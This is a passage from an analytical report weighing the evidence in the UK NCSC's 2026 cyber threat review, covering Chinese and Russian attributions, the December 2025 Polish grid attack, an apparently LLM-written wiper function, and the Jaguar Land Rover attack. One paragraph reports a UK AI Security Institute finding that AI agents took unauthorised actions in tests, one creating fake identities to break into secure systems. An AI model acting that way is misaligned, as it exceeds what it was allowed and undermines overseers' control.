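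The figure is weaker evidence for Horne's claim that the problem is neglected flaws and not new methods, because the categories are so broad that they would be expected to cover most break-ins. An attack through an internet-facing application counts the same whether the attacker used a flaw the owner had ignored for three years or one nobody knew about the day before. An incident would also be among the 88% if an AI model wrote the phishing message or found the flaw.

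### More flaws found, but no matching rise in exploitation

Officials cite the surge in vulnerabilities that suppliers are finding as evidence that AI is already transforming cyber security. But according to Martin, experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation when the review came out.

One reason may be that defenders are finding most of these flaws. Horne said at the launch that AI "is enabling vulnerabilities to be found and fixed faster than ever". A flaw that a supplier finds and fixes before any attacker knows of it endangers only customers who are slow to install the patch. Attackers have also never needed most of the flaws available to them. For example, a criminal who can already get in with a stolen password gains little from a thousand new vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. On this view, the surge in discoveries could make systems safer overall, provided owners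 install the patches promptly.

Exploitation may also be rising without anyone noticing, or it may rise after a delay. AI should shorten the time attackers need to build an exploit, but not necessarily the months victims may take to discover a break-in.

The attacks described in the NCSC's November blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), do not fill the gap. Martin reports that the NCSC's examples of the weaknesses involved were a forgotten key and an unprotected API (a connection through which programs exchange data). An AI agent that finds a forgotten key in minutes is a problem for the key's owner, but it is unrelated to the record numbers of patches. The evidence so far shows AI speeding up the search for old mistakes. Large-scale exploitation of the newly discovered flaws is still mostly a prediction.

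### What the counts leave out

The NCSC can count only the attacks it knows about. The ICO's 1,371 cyber incidents in three months would come to almost 5,500 over a year, three times the number of reports the NCSC received. Even the ICO learns only of incidents that organisations discover and choose to report. Constantin notes that the NCSC's Early Warning service also alerted 8,500 organisations to a suspected compromise during the review's year. That is more than four times the number of reports the NCSC received, though some of the alerts will have been false alarms.

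Reporting habits can change the totals even if the number of attacks stays the same. After a year of headlines about attacks on well-known retailers, companies may be quicker to call the NCSC, which would raise the totals. A company that fears for its reputation may pay a ransom without reporting the attack.

Espionage is the largest gap in the incident counts. Undetected intrusions are not counted, and one found after three years will probably be counted in the year of discovery. The total can therefore rise because defenders have become better at detecting intrusions, or fall because a state has become better at hiding them. This matters most for China, whose activity the NCSC calls the most sophisticated it faces. A year with few known Chinese intrusions could mean that few took place or that many went undetected.

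The totals also count every incident equally. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover, which the NCSC says held back UK economic growth, counts as one nationally significant incident, the same as the mildest Category 3 case.

The totals don't show how often attackers used AI. The "marked rise" since September is the closest the NCSC has come to measuring this, but Martin's report of it includes no figures. The rise probably reflects the crudest uses of AI, because the automated hacking tools behind these attacks are easy to detect. An attacker who asks a chatbot to improve a phishing email leaves much less trace. To publish a useful count, the NCSC would first have to decide whether using AI for such an email makes an attack AI-assisted.

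## Attributed operations: China

Incident counts miss most successful spying, so the public case about Chinese hacking relies largely on attributions. In the review, the NCSC calls Chinese activity the "most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge" facing the UK, according to ABC News.

"Most sophisticated" is a ranking, whereas the NCSC had previously tended to describe China's abilities without comparing them with anyone else's. In 2023 the NCSC wrote of a "sophisticated capability to pursue strategic objectives". In 2024 Horne called China "a highly sophisticated cyber actor", and the 2025 review, quoted in The Independent, called it "highly sophisticated and capable". The new wording does not necessarily mean that China became more dangerous in 2026, because the NCSC might also have put it first in earlier years had it ranked countries.

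Other officials used similar language this year. In April, Horne said China's intelligence and military agencies showed an "eye-watering level of sophistication", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*. In May, GCHQ director Anne Keast-Butler called China "a science and tech superpower", according to *The U.K.’s top spy says the window to stay ahead of China* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

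Jamie Collier of Google's threat intelligence group told Infosecurity Magazine that hostile states are difficult to compare because their goals differ so much. The NCSC partly avoids this problem by ranking each state on a different quality. It ranks China as the most sophisticated and Russia as the most audacious, but these rankings don't show which is more dangerous to a particular organisation.

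The review includes a case study of Russia's attack on Poland's energy grid, but neither ABC News nor Constantin names a Chinese operation in its account of the review. The best public evidence for the NCSC's description of China is therefore in earlier attributions, most of which predate the year under review.

### Where the sophistication lies

Collier described Chinese activity as quieter and more persistent than Russian activity. He said Chinese groups had typically moved away from traditional targets towards "edge infrastructure", such as routers and the VPN devices that let staff connect from outside. These devices connect directly to the internet, and many cannot run the security software used on ordinary office computers. An intruder in a router can see the traffic passing through it and may stay there for years.

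Breaking into such a device can take little skill, since even state-linked hackers often use flaws that already have a patch. Chinese groups may be sophisticated mainly in how they choose a position, stay hidden and run many operations at once. A state with excellent zero-day exploits also has a reason to save them for targets it cannot reach any other way.

New Zealand's cyber agency, also called the National Cyber Security Centre, holds a similar view. *China is its most persistent state-backed cyber threat* (2026), an article on the news site ChinaTechNews.com, reports that the agency called China "the most persistent and capable state actor" operating there. The agency suspected links to states, including Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China, in 86 of 369 potentially significant incidents in the year to June 2026. The two agencies share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance,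 so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent observers. It is still some evidence, because they deal with different victims.

### The December 2025 sanctions

On 9 December 2025, three months into the year under review, the UK froze the assets of two Chinese companies, Sichuan Anxun Information Technology (i-Soon) and Integrity Technology Group (Integrity Tech). The foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, accused them of "vast and indiscriminate" cyber activities against the UK and its allies, according to Arab News' *Beijing protests ‘political’ UK sanctions on Chinese cyber firms* (2025).

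DIGIT reports that the UK government accused i-Soon of "researching, exploiting and sharing vulnerabilities" in British public and private networks, and of helping others who were planning attacks. DIGIT writes that i-Soon targeted more than 80 foreign governments and private businesses, but UKPOL's *UK Sanctions China-based Cyber Firms after Global Hacking Campaign* puts the figure at more than 80 IT systems. One government can own dozens of systems, so UKPOL's figure could mean far fewer victims.

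Integrity Tech allegedly ran a covert network that hackers used against UK public sector systems. Such networks consist of ordinary devices, like home routers and cameras, infected without their owners' knowledge. Hackers send their traffic through these devices so that it appears to come from a household, perhaps in the victim's own country. Blocking foreign traffic then achieves little, and tracing the connection leads investigators to the owner of an infected device instead of the hackers.

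Reports of the sanctions are vague about which parts of the Chinese state the companies served. UKPOL describes a growing industry of private contractors that sell tools, data and services. NTD's *UK Hits Chinese Cyber Firms With Sanctions Over Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that US authorities had accused both companies of acting for the Chinese Communist Party. NTD was founded by practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the party bans. The US case against i-Soon is more precise. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged eight i-Soon employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. It said i-Soon's customers also included the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. DIGIT notes that the US offered up to $10 million for information on ten people associated with the company.

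Much of the public evidence on i-Soon came from a leak rather than from either government. In February 2024 somebody posted hundreds of the company's internal files online, including contracts, marketing material and staff chats. The files are unusually good evidence because they bear on the link between a hacking group and a government, which outsiders normally cannot check. The public evidence on Integrity Tech comes more from official accounts. The FBI announced in September 2024 that it had disrupted a network of more than 200,000 infected devices that it said the company ran, and the NCSC and its Five Eyes partners published technical details.

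The sanctions add little to this evidence. Ministers can impose them with only "reasonable grounds to suspect" that a company was involved, a legal test that matches no phrase on the probability yardstick. An asset freeze has little effect on a company that keeps no money in Britain, although it makes it illegal for British firms to pay that company. The main effect of the sanctions was probably to show that the UK endorsed accusations the US had already made.

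According to the US Justice Department's charges, i-Soon sometimes broke into systems at a ministry's request and sometimes on its own initiative, hoping to sell what it found. That helps explain why Cooper called the activity indiscriminate, because a contractor working on speculation will try any target that might interest a buyer. An i-Soon intrusion is therefore weak evidence that Beijing had a plan for the network involved.

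### The telecoms campaign

In August 2025, just before the review's year began, the NCSC and twelve allied agencies publicly linked three other China-based companies to a worldwide campaign against critical networks. Infosecurity Magazine notes that this activity overlaps with that of Salt Typhoon, security companies' usual name for the group behind the compromise of US telecoms networks that American authorities reported in 2024.

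The agencies said the three companies had supplied China's intelligence services, including parts of its army and the Ministry of State Security. They warned that the stolen data could help those services track people's communications and movements around the world. They also said the hackers had had success exploiting publicly known flaws, and that the agencies had not seen them use zero-day exploits. The campaign therefore fits the NCSC's description of Chinese activity as sustained better than its description of it as "sophisticated", at least if sophistication means new ways of breaking in.

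Horne said in a 2024 speech that all sectors of UK society were under threat of data theft, not only the traditional targets of intelligence services. Such a campaign can affect many people because a phone network holds records on everyone who uses it. A spy who wants one official's movements may also collect those of millions of other people.

### Spying and footholds

A state may break into an infrastructure company to steal information or to prepare to disrupt it later. The second is often called pre-positioning. Both usually begin the same way, and the victim may at first see only an unfamiliar login.

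Investigators infer whether an intruder is spying or preparing for sabotage from the target and from what the intruder does after getting in. At a water company, a spy might copy emails, contracts and customer records, while an intruder preparing for sabotage might study how the pumps are controlled, collect working passwords and take almost nothing else. A long and careful intrusion at a small utility is hard to explain as espionage if the utility holds no secrets worth stealing.

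| Operation | Attribution | Targets | What it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions into US infrastructure | NCSC and allies, May 2023 | US critical infrastructure networks | Foothold |
| Compromise of US telecoms | US authorities, autumn 2024 | Telecoms networks | Spying |
| Campaign involving three companies | NCSC and twelve allied agencies, August 2025 | Critical networks worldwide | Spying |
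| i-Soon | UK sanctions, December 2025 | More than 80 government and private systems | Spying |
| Integrity Tech | UK sanctions, December 2025 | UK public sector networks | Spying, though the network could serve either purpose |

Only the two sanctions cases fall within the review's year, and neither is good evidence that China was preparing to disrupt British services.

Most of the evidence for footholds comes from the United States. In a joint advisory of May 2023, the NCSC and its partners described Chinese state-sponsored activity against US critical infrastructure networks and warned that hackers could use the same methods worldwide. Security companies call the group responsible Volt Typhoon. In February 2024 US agencies said that the group's targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage, and that it was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict.

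The worry that China would do the same in Britain is reasonable, but the warning that the methods would work anywhere was about what was possible. China has a stronger reason to prepare against the US, which has military commitments in the Pacific. In a war over Taiwan, American ports and bases would matter a great deal to China, and a British water company would probably matter less.

The NCSC judges it highly likely that China intends to use AI for operations against critical national infrastructure. According to The Straits Times, Horne extended this at the launch to "other strategic targets", which could include government departments or defence companies. If "operations" includes spying, the public record makes the intent easy to believe, and the main question is whether China would use AI. There is much less public evidence that China intends disruption.

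In his RUSI lecture, Horne linked a share of critical national infrastructure incidents to states, but his figure combines different countries and does not separate spying from preparations for sabotage.

### Evidence of AI use

None of the public evidence in these five cases shows that the hackers used AI. The UK's reasons for sanctioning i-Soon and Integrity Tech did not include AI use, and the telecoms campaign relied on known flaws in network equipment.

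These attributions are weak evidence of how much Chinese groups use AI now. The i-Soon files and much of the activity behind the other attributions date from 2024 or earlier, before AI models could carry out much of an attack on their own. Attributions generally come months or years after an operation, so if Chinese groups began to use AI heavily in 2026, governments might not describe it publicly until 2027 or 2028. The evidence that helps identify a hacker, such as a server, a payment or a contract, also seldom shows how the hacker wrote a message or found a flaw. AI companies' reports of Chinese groups misusing their models are a better source for that.

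The attributions suggest that contractors would benefit from AI. A contractor that sells stolen data has a commercial reason to automate, because cheaper break-ins increase its profit and let it attempt more of them before it has a buyer. China appears to have many such companies. If the NCSC is right that AI multiplies what skilled attackers can do, this market could spread the use of AI faster than orders from a ministry would.

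### China's reply

China rejected the December sanctions within a day. According to Guo and Li, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law. He said "we firmly oppose spreading disinformation out of political agenda" and condemned the UK's "political manipulation under the pretext of cybersecurity". China also lodged protests with the UK in Beijing and London.

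The ministry responded similarly to New Zealand in September 2026. *China is its most persistent state-backed cyber threat* reports that a spokesperson urged the New Zealand agency to "stop spreading lies and creating conflict" and to do more for mutual trust. The spokesperson again said that China cracks down on hacking in accordance with the law.

Neither statement deals with the evidence. The ministry could have said that i-Soon's files were forged, that the police had never been a customer, or that China would investigate the company under the laws it says it enforces. A general statement that China opposes hacking is compatible with all of these and with the accusations being true. The complaint about political motives is somewhat stronger, since ministers do choose when to announce an attribution, but an attribution can be accurate even when its timing is politically convenient.

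Global Times published a more substantial reply to the review, though it came from an industry expert, Xiao Xinguang of Antiy, and not from the government. Xiao claims that Western countries lead in turning AI into a weapon. He also argues that they identified these attack capabilities first and then accused China of them, which he calls logically incoherent. He thinks their real aim is to keep the ability to launch AI attacks at any time while denying their targets the right to build deterrents and countermeasures.

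Guo and Li support this with two examples. The first is a Financial Times report from June that the AI company Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency deploy its Mythos model for offensive cyber operations, with engineers working inside the agency. It was unclear whether the engineers were assisting active operations, but one person close to the matter said Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. The second is a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that AI agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions during the institute's tests. One agent created fake online identities to get into secure systems.

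The first example is relevant and uncomfortable for the UK. If the Financial Times is right, Britain's closest ally is preparing to use AI in the way the NCSC warns that China intends to, and people who read only the review could conclude that only hostile states are interested. The second example is much weaker because the institute was testing the models for dangerous behaviour and disclosed its findings, which is hardly evidence of a weapons programme.

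The first example does not undermine the NCSC's warning, because American progress also gives China a stronger motive to develop similar tools. A country can consistently discover a capability and then warn that others will use it, as governments did with nuclear weapons. Xiao's defence of a right to build deterrents comes close to accepting that China should have offensive AI. That position would be understandable for a large state, but it is hard to reconcile with the Foreign Ministry's opposition to all hacking.

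Xiao also said that some British politicians and agencies support an American push to let private firms carry out cyber strikes for the state. If so, the UK will find it harder to object to China's contractors simply because they are private. It would have to object instead to what they do, such as breaking into systems indiscriminately and selling the results, which is closer to Cooper's complaint in December.

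## Attributed operations: Russia

The NCSC ranks Russia first for audacity. Audacity concerns what a state is willing to do, so a country can lead on it with fairly ordinary tools. Constantin's account of the review includes only one Russian operation, the case study of the December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid, and she gives no other basis for the ranking.

The attack supports the label well. Poland belongs to both NATO and the EU, the attackers struck during cold weather and snowstorms, and they demanded no money. CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cyber response teams, compared the attacks to arson and called them a significant escalation in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* of 30 January 2026.

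### What happened on 29 December 2025

The attackers hit four kinds of target on the same day. The targets included two combined heat and power plants, which generate electricity and pipe the leftover heat to nearby homes.

| Target | Damage done | Damage avoided |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Grid companies lost contact with the sites and could not control them remotely | The farms kept generating |
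| Large heat and power plant with nearly half a million heat customers | Theft of data over a long period, and some destruction on a server | Security software stopped the wiping of more than 100 computers |
| Smaller heat and power plant serving 50,000 residents | A steam turbine and a water treatment system stopped | Residents kept their heat |
| Manufacturing company | Attackers ran a script that destroys files; extent unclear | Unclear |

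At the farms, the attackers disabled controllers in the substations that connect each site to the grid. Much of this equipment still had its factory passwords, which fits Horne's argument about neglected security basics. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation as well. It is unclear whether they chose not to, did not know how, or ran out of time.

The large plant had shown signs of an intruder since March 2025. The intruder was particularly interested in industrial control systems and by late July had copied the organisation's database of login details. The activity then stopped until late in the year. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people came back, but thought the pattern suggested one patient attacker. On 29 December the attackers released a wiper, malware that destroys data. Security software halted it, and a slightly altered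 version failed later that day.

For most of 2025, a defender could reasonably have taken this intrusion for espionage. The distinction between spying and preparing for sabotage is important in judging Chinese operations, but it may not become clear until the sabotage happens.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published in August, gave the first public account of the attack on the smaller of two heat and power plants that Prime Minister Donald Tusk had mentioned in January. The attackers reached the plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that a grid company used to communicate with its sites. CERT Polska believes nobody had seen this route in a real attack before. A faulty setting let any device on the network contact any other. CERT Polska found the same setting at many Polish organisations and thinks it is common abroad.

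According to the full Polish text, CERT Polska's *Uzupełnienie raportu z incydentu w sektorze energii 29 grudnia 2025*, the turbine stopped at about 7 a.m. during maintenance work, so the plant's owner blamed a subcontractor's engineers and reported the failure for information only. Staff began repairs at about 7:30, but the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10. CERT Polska investigated the failure as an attack because it knew about the other attacks. If this had been the only target that day, the attack might have been recorded as a maintenance error. British incident counts presumably miss some cases in the same way.

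### The figure of 500,000 people

The NCSC says 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had worked. A July UK government press release, *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, gives the same number and specifies electricity.

Polish officials gave almost the same number for heating. ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* reports Tusk's statement that Poland had prevented the attack from cutting off heat for nearly 500,000 people, which matches CERT Polska's figure for the large plant's heat customers. Most likely, someone in Britain turned a heating figure into an electricity figure. British officials may have a separate estimate for electricity, since the plant also generates it, but the press release does not mention one.

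There is little published evidence for a power cut on that scale. CERT Polska reports that losing all 30 farms at once would not have affected the stability of the Polish power system at the time. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites*, a summary by Thailand's response team, gives the affected capacity as about 1.2 gigawatts, or roughly 5% of the national total. Dragos, a security company that specialises in industrial systems, was more worried and warned that such attacks can destabilise a grid's frequency even when they do not directly cut anyone off. This is compatible with CERT Polska's finding, because Dragos was describing this type of attack in general.

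A senior Polish minister said at the time that the country had come "very close" to a blackout, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. That claim is hard to reconcile with CERT Polska's analysis, at least for the farms.

Even the heating figure assumes that a successful attack on the large plant would have stopped the heat. The attackers tried to destroy data on computers and servers there, and CERT Polska does not say that this would have cut off heating. They came closer to doing so at the smaller plant, where they stopped machinery, but it serves only 50,000 people, a tenth as many. Losing heat in a Polish winter would still be dangerous for those residents.

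The British press release says the attack "failed", which is true only if the aim was to cut off customers. SC Media UK describes the aim as disrupting communication between renewable energy equipment and grid companies, which the attack on the farms achieved.

### Which Russian agency was responsible

In January Tusk said, without offering hard evidence, that Russian intelligence services may have been involved. Researchers soon agreed that Russia was responsible but disagreed about which agency. The security companies Dragos and ESET blamed Sandworm, which Dragos calls Electrum and researchers link to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Both companies had only moderate confidence, according to The Hacker News (2026).

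CERT Polska instead found a match with a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra and others call Berserk Bear or Dragonfly. GDN Online reports that the FBI had linked this group to the FSB's Centre 16 on 20 August 2025. Centre 16 is the FSB's signals intelligence arm, with an official role similar to GCHQ's.

The UK and the EU publicly blamed Centre 16 on 13 July 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Russia Blamed for Cyberattack on Poland's Power Grid* (2026), and announced their first joint package of cyber sanctions the same day. This was more than five months after CERT Polska's report.

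CERT Polska bases its argument on the servers and routers the attackers had taken over to hide their location. The traffic between these devices largely matched what Cisco and the FBI had described for Static Tundra. The overlap covered the first break-ins, data theft, delivery of the wiper and damage to server disks.

The malware is some evidence that Sandworm was involved. DynoWiper, the wiper used at the large plant and at least one farm, resembled earlier Sandworm wipers in general design and behaviour, and the attackers spread it with a technique Sandworm had used. But CERT Polska found no shared code in the script that spread it, and judged the resemblance between the wipers too weak for an attribution. It could not establish whether Sandworm had taken any part.

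Sandworm's history also made it an obvious suspect. The group has repeatedly carried out destructive attacks in Ukraine, including against energy companies, and has attacked organisations in Poland. CERT Polska knew of no earlier destructive attack publicly attributed to Static Tundra. Past behaviour therefore pointed towards the GRU, despite the server evidence for the FSB.

One side may be wrong. Or the two agencies may have cooperated, with the FSB supplying access and the GRU the means of destruction. But a simple handover fits the evidence poorly, because CERT Polska found the Static Tundra overlap in the destructive stage as well as the break-ins. The FSB's hackers may instead have copied Sandworm's methods, which security companies have described publicly for years. CERT Polska's evidence seems stronger, because it concerns infrastructure the attackers used in this operation, whereas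 anyone can imitate a general design.

Whether Sandworm or Centre 16 was responsible matters more to defenders than to diplomats. Sandworm is a known saboteur, so its involvement would indicate little change. Centre 16 has a long record of spying on energy companies, and its involvement would mean that it has begun to carry out destructive attacks. In that case, an operator that once found Static Tundra in its network and treated the incident as espionage would have reason to re-examine it.

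The disagreement barely weakens the case against the Russian state, since both suspects are part of it. But all the investigators rely on earlier work linking each group to its agency, so an error in that work would carry over into their attributions.

It is harder to tell how much the British and European announcement adds. The UK press release states the attribution as fact, gives no evidence and uses no term from the probability yardstick. GCHQ may have intercepted messages that prove the attribution, or ministers may have relied largely on what Poland told them. In the second case, the announcement would show that Poland's allies trust CERT Polska, but it would not add independent evidence.

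The NCSC responded to the attack in February, well before ministers named a culprit, by sending British utilities an alert about Russian state intrusions. Computer Weekly's *Russia’s cyber attacks on Polish utilities draws NCSC alert* noted at the time that people had blamed both FSB and GRU units.

### A wiper that a language model probably helped to write

CERT Polska found signs of AI use in one of the two wiper families, LazyWiper, a short script that the attackers used only at the manufacturing company. The team judged that a large language model had likely generated the function that overwrites files. The function's coding style and layout differed from the rest of the script, and it contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write.

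This is reasonable evidence, but not proof, that a model wrote the function. The difference in style suggests that the function had a separate origin, but it could have come from another programmer or a website. The comments point more directly to a model, although people also write bad comments. An AI company's record of the request or the attacker's own files would be firmer evidence. CERT Polska is also slightly inconsistent about how much of the script a model wrote. Its analysis of the malware attributes one function to a model, but it then says a model likely generated most of the script.

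The AI did not noticeably improve the attack. The overwriting method was apparently meant to save time by skipping parts of each file, but CERT Polska found it much slower in practice than overwriting whole files. The manufacturer was an opportunistic target with no link to the other victims. CERT Polska reported no sign of AI in DynoWiper.

LazyWiper would count as AI-powered malware only in the wider sense, since nothing in CERT Polska's description suggests that it used an AI model while running. It also made no ransom demand, so it would not have fulfilled the NCSC's ransomware forecast.

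Parts of the operation were automated, but not necessarily with AI. At the farms, the attackers' tools worked through devices in numerical order and stopped working on a section of the network after a failure. An ordinary script behaves this way, whereas an AI agent would more plausibly have tried another approach. The attack is therefore an early sign that Russia's hackers were trying AI, but it otherwise gives little support to the forecast that Russia will routinely use AI by 2028.

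CERT Polska did find that AI may have made the attackers harder to identify, because the script had no distinctive features that pointed to its author. Investigators often rely on a programmer's habits, which code from a widely available model may not show. If more hackers write their tools with such models, investigators will have less evidence of the kind that pointed to Sandworm and will depend more on servers, payments and intercepted messages.

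### Other accusations against Russian state bodies

The July sanctions covered much more than the Polish attack. The UK government named 24 people and organisations, including three senior GRU figures whom it accused of directing cyber and hybrid operations. It said the cyber division of GRU Unit 29155 had worked with criminals and a company called IMPULS to recruit hackers from Russian universities.

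Britain also sanctioned people behind Lumma Stealer, malware that collects passwords and other sensitive information from infected devices. It said Russia had used credentials stolen by Lumma for espionage around the world. The National Crime Agency counted at least 2,100 Lumma victims in the UK in six months. A criminal infection on an employee's home computer can therefore help a foreign intelligence service, even if the criminal didn't intend it to. The government went further and said that Russian intelligence agencies had tasked criminals with collecting intelligence for them.

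Another ten people on the list work for Rybar, a media company that the UK accuses of spreading false stories about Ukraine and interfering in elections in Moldova and Armenia. That is propaganda rather than hacking, so it is weak evidence about the cyber threat.

The United States and agencies in a dozen allied countries warned in a joint advisory that Centre 16's hackers were scanning the internet for devices with default or weak passwords, The Record reports. This agrees with what CERT Polska found at the farms. The EU said that Centre 16's activities included infiltrating government networks and sabotaging infrastructure, and listed nine member states as targets.

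France published the longest record. Its Cyber Crisis Coordination Center identified 11 interception centres across Russia and said that one of them, Unit 61240, concentrated on France. The French cases in The Record and in OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* include:

- government ministry systems in 2014
- email accounts at the defence ministry in 2017
- the French embassy in Moscow in 2018
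- a server of the national judicial system in 2019
- a research institute that works with the defence industry, in February 2025

These look like espionage, as one would expect from a signals intelligence agency. They make the Polish attack look more like a departure for Centre 16, if Centre 16 was responsible.

Evidence for Russian audacity also comes from elsewhere in Europe. Newsday reported in April that authorities in Sweden, Poland, Denmark and Norway had warned in recent months of Russia-linked hackers targeting critical infrastructure, including power plants and dams. In May, Poland's domestic intelligence service said that intrusions at water treatment facilities had posed "a direct risk" to the continuity of supply. None of these warnings concerns Britain, and targeting a dam does not necessarily mean damaging it, but they suggest that the NCSC could have supported its label with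 more than one case.

Constantin's account of the review does not include the GRU sanctions, Lumma Stealer or the French cases.

### Pro-Russian hacktivists

Hacktivists hack for a political cause. The NCSC regards pro-Russian hacktivist groups as aligned with the Russian state but outside its formal control. On 20 January 2026, three weeks after the Polish attack, TechRepublic's *NCSC Warns of Increased Russian Hacktivist Threat to UK Online Services* (2026) reported an NCSC alert that these groups were increasing their disruption of British infrastructure and public services.

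The NCSC focused its advice on denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers send a service so many requests that genuine users cannot get through. It told organisations to identify where their service could be overloaded and whether they or a supplier were responsible for each of those points. These attacks are usually temporary and destroy nothing, so a council website going down for a day is much less serious than data-wiping malware in a power plant's network. But TechRepublic also reported that the groups were moving beyond simply disrupting websites.

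The boundary between hacktivists and the Russian state is unclear. The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, described a Russian "cyber ecosystem" made up of intelligence agencies, criminals, hacktivists and private companies. This arrangement lets Moscow benefit from attacks without ordering them and, in some cases, truthfully deny involvement. It also makes attribution less useful, because identifying a group's members may not show whether any official instructed them.

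Hacktivists' behaviour is also poor evidence that Russia itself is audacious. They want publicity, so they claim responsibility loudly and have a reason to exaggerate their success. Those behind the Polish attack, by contrast, wiped the logs of the devices they had used. Constantin does not mention hacktivists in her account of the review.

### Russia's response

The Kremlin has repeatedly denied carrying out offensive cyber operations. In June 2026, President Vladimir Putin called European allegations of sabotage and cyberattacks baseless and said Europeans were using them to justify their own "aggressive plans" against Russia, according to The Record.

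Putin issued his general denial a month before the UK and the EU formally blamed Centre 16, so he was not responding to their announcement. The Russian embassy in Washington did not respond to a request for comment on CERT Polska's January findings, GDN Online reports. Reuters (2026) also got no immediate reply from the embassy in London about Horne's June lecture, in which he named Russia among the states targeting essential services.

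Putin's point about motive deserves some weight. European governments do want public support for defence spending and for Ukraine, and an attack on a power grid in midwinter helps them argue for both. The inflated electricity figure shows that officials can get details wrong in ways that overstate the threat. But CERT Polska published technical evidence that other researchers can examine, including samples of the malware. It also reported that the loss of the 30 farms never put the grid at risk, which is less alarming than the minister's talk of a near blackout. A report written as propaganda would be unlikely to include that finding.

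## Criminal attacks and what they cost

Most cyber attacks on British organisations are attempts to make money, probably including the costliest on record, against the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR). As Constantin reports it, the review's account of criminals mostly covers costs and the familiar methods behind most successful attacks, and names no leading gang, although the review ranks China and Russia.

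### Why ransomware is common but states cause most serious incidents

In prepared remarks for an April 2026 speech, quoted in Insurance Journal's *UK Says Iran, China Drive Regular Significant Cyberattacks* (2026), Horne called crime such as ransomware "the most prevalent threat to the vast majority of organizations". He also said that most nationally significant incidents now came "directly or indirectly from nation states".

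The two statements are compatible because they cover very different numbers of attacks. More than 600,000 British businesses reported a breach or attack in a single year, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025). The NCSC graded only 80 incidents as nationally significant in the review's year. If states were behind more than half of those, criminals were behind 39 at most. Ransomware can therefore be the main danger to nearly every business and still account for a minority of nationally significant incidents.

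The grading scale widens the gap. Criminals tend to choose victims who are easy to attack and able to pay, and many of these victims are too small for an attack to reach Category 3. States are more interested in ministries and telecoms companies, where an intrusion can reach Category 3 even if it disrupts nothing.

Crime can also do more damage than the incident count suggests. In RUSI's *Times Radio with John Pienaar* (2025), a commentator from the think tank said cybercrime was having the biggest impact on the UK, "not China or Russia or Iran or North Korea". The commentator was judging disruption, which Horne's incident count doesn't measure.

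Horne's "now" suggests a change from the year before. CPO Magazine reports that in the previous review, the majority of the most severe incidents involved ransomware or threats to release stolen data. This gives some support to the idea that the NCSC's serious cases have shifted from criminals towards states. But if "indirectly" includes gangs that Russia merely tolerates, the same mix of attacks could have produced Horne's majority.

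### The attack on Jaguar Land Rover

The attack began in late August 2025, according to Wells (2025) in Reinsurance News. Production stopped on 1 September, and JLR announced the incident the next day. JLR (2025) said in its November results that it first responded by shutting down all its systems worldwide.

JLR stopped its factories to contain the attack. Intruders can halt an assembly line without reaching its machines, because a carmaker also needs computers to order parts, track vehicles and pay suppliers. It is unclear how much damage the attackers would have done if JLR had kept its systems running.

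The shutdown affected the British plants at Solihull, Halewood and Wolverhampton, as well as factories abroad. teiss' *Cyberattack Drains £196m From JLR's Quarterly Results* reports that staff stayed at home for weeks and UK dealers could not register new cars or supply parts. Suppliers suddenly lost a major customer. The disruption affected more than 5,000 other organisations, according to the Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), a British non-profit that estimates the cost of large cyber incidents.

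JLR gave priority to restoring systems that served customers, dealers and suppliers, including those it needed to sell finished vehicles and bring in cash. It also reopened its parts warehouse so that garages could repair cars already on the road. Manufacturing resumed in phases from 8 October, after stopping for more than five weeks. The engine plant in Wolverhampton restarted first, followed by the car factories at Nitra in Slovakia and at Solihull (JLR, 2025).

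JLR's production returned to normal by mid-November, but sales took longer to recover because the company still had to ship the new cars around the world. It sold 59,200 vehicles to dealers from October to December, 43.3% fewer than a year earlier (JLR, 2026). The attack, the phasing out of old Jaguar models and new US tariffs all contributed to the fall.

The CMC did not expect a full recovery until January 2026, according to MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025), a news summary from an intelligence centre in Maryland. This is consistent with JLR's date because the CMC was looking at suppliers and dealers as well as JLR's own factories.

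JLR arranged a £2 billion bridge loan in September and a £1.5 billion commercial loan in October, the second with a guarantee from UK Export Finance, a government body. It also set up a £500 million scheme to pay qualifying suppliers as soon as it scheduled production, before they delivered. JLR (2026) listed the government-backed loan as still undrawn at the end of December, though the guarantee had helped to reassure lenders and suppliers.

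The attack could be one of the 80 nationally significant incidents in the 2026 review or one of the 204 in the previous review, depending on which date the NCSC used. The 2026 review covers incidents from 1 September 2025, the day production stopped, but the intrusion began earlier.

### Who attacked Jaguar Land Rover

Within days of the attack, a group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed responsibility on the messaging service Telegram and posted screenshots that appeared to come from inside JLR's network. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* describes the group as a loosely affiliated hacking collective. Its name combines those of three earlier groups, Scattered Spider, Lapsus$ and ShinyHunters, whose known members include young English speakers.

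The claim is plausible but unproven. Screenshots can show that someone had access without showing who broke in first, and members of a loose collective can claim one another's work. JLR does not name an attacker in its results statements or say how the intruders got in, whether they used ransomware or whether anyone demanded payment, so any account of the method is tentative.

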